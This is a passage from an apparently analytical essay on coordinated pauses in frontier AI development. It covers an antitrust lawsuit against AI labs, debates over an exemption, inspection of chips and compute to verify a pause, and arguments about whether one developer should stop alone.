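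On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. They want triple damages but don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

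The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement to slow down, because the public plans mostly concern testing and standards. But a company that reads the complaint could reasonably hesitate to say publicly that it will pause if its rivals do.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration responded with scorn, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission also doubted the companies' sincerity, as Law360 reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some senators had tried to attach an exemption to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold,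 2026).

Critics are right that with a broad antitrust exemption, the leading companies could hold back better products, save money on research and describe the result as caution. Congress could instead protect only pauses that follow a failed outside test, end when the model passes, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already allows narrow safety cooperation of this kind. Until an agency or court confirms that it does, a law that makes every developer stop is safer. It would also remove the fear of handing rivals the lead, at least among the companies it covers.

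### Checking that everyone has stopped

Countries have kept a joint halt without inspectors when they could watch each other from a distance. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The halt lasted nearly three years, even though France, which hadn't joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly began a long series of tests. In 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell small ones from earthquakes.

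Training an AI model is closer to an underground test. Outsiders may be able to see that a data centre is busy, but the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. An inspector would have to go inside and compare the company's chips and electricity use with its records of what was running. A company with 100,000 chips and records for only 80,000 of them would have to explain what the other 20,000 were doing.

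OpenAI's Control Room could make it easier to keep a stop in place, because it already checks whether each research job has permission to run. During a joint pause, an outside inspector could control the permissions for the paused work. The inspector would still need to look for chips outside the system, including rented ones.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some of it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer gains 1 by breaking the agreement. If inspectors catch half the cheats, any penalty above 2 makes cheating a loss on average. If they catch only a tenth, the penalty has to be above 10, and a company might reasonably refuse to risk a penalty that large over a false accusation.

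Felstead reports Anthropic's view that a credible pause must also specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The terms should cover preparations too, because if researchers can perfect new methods on small models during the pause, models' abilities may jump when it ends. Developers could avoid this by restarting in stages and testing after each one.

### Answering the race argument

The argument for not stopping alone works only for a developer that is much more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe that about itself. Suppose both developers in the opening example actually have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a pause still removes three percentage points from the risk of whoever takes it. A lone pause then lowers the overall risk from 10 to 8.5 percent, even though the developer that pauses loses its lead. Because of the selection and bias described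 earlier, the people running a company are poor judges of whether they are the careful ones. Outside evaluators who have worked at several companies could judge this better.

The argument also assumes that the careful developer will put its lead to good use. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on progress on safety, progress on evaluating risk, and restraint in developing new abilities. A company that uses its lead only to get further ahead gains none of that safety. Anthropic's promise to delay if it clearly leads is valuable because it commits the company to using its lead for safety. But the company can keep saying it isn't far enough ahead, so a director should ask how large a lead would be enough.

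A pause by one developer can also change what rivals do. In the original example, with risks of 5 and 15 percent, the pause raised the overall risk to 8.5 percent because the rival's risk stayed at 15 percent. If the pause led the rival to cut its risk to 12 percent, the overall risk would fall to 7 percent. A cut to 14 percent would be enough to cancel the increase.

Events in 2026 give some support to this hope. Amodei gave OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for proposing to slow down, and urged every developer to act as if it had happened to them. But he was responding to the accident rather than to OpenAI's pause, and there is no good evidence that the pause led a rival to stop. Appeals not prompted by an accident have had less effect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer in an open letter to pause for six months, and Felstead notes that none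 did.

A developer that stops alone should therefore try to make its evidence useful to others. The invented company could publish the test its model failed, so that rivals and regulators could run it on other models. It could pause for a fixed 60 days, which limits what it loses if nobody follows. Its lawyers would probably advise against telling rivals that it will extend the pause if they join, given the September lawsuit. They would have less reason to object if the company took the failed test to a regulator and asked for a rule for every developer.
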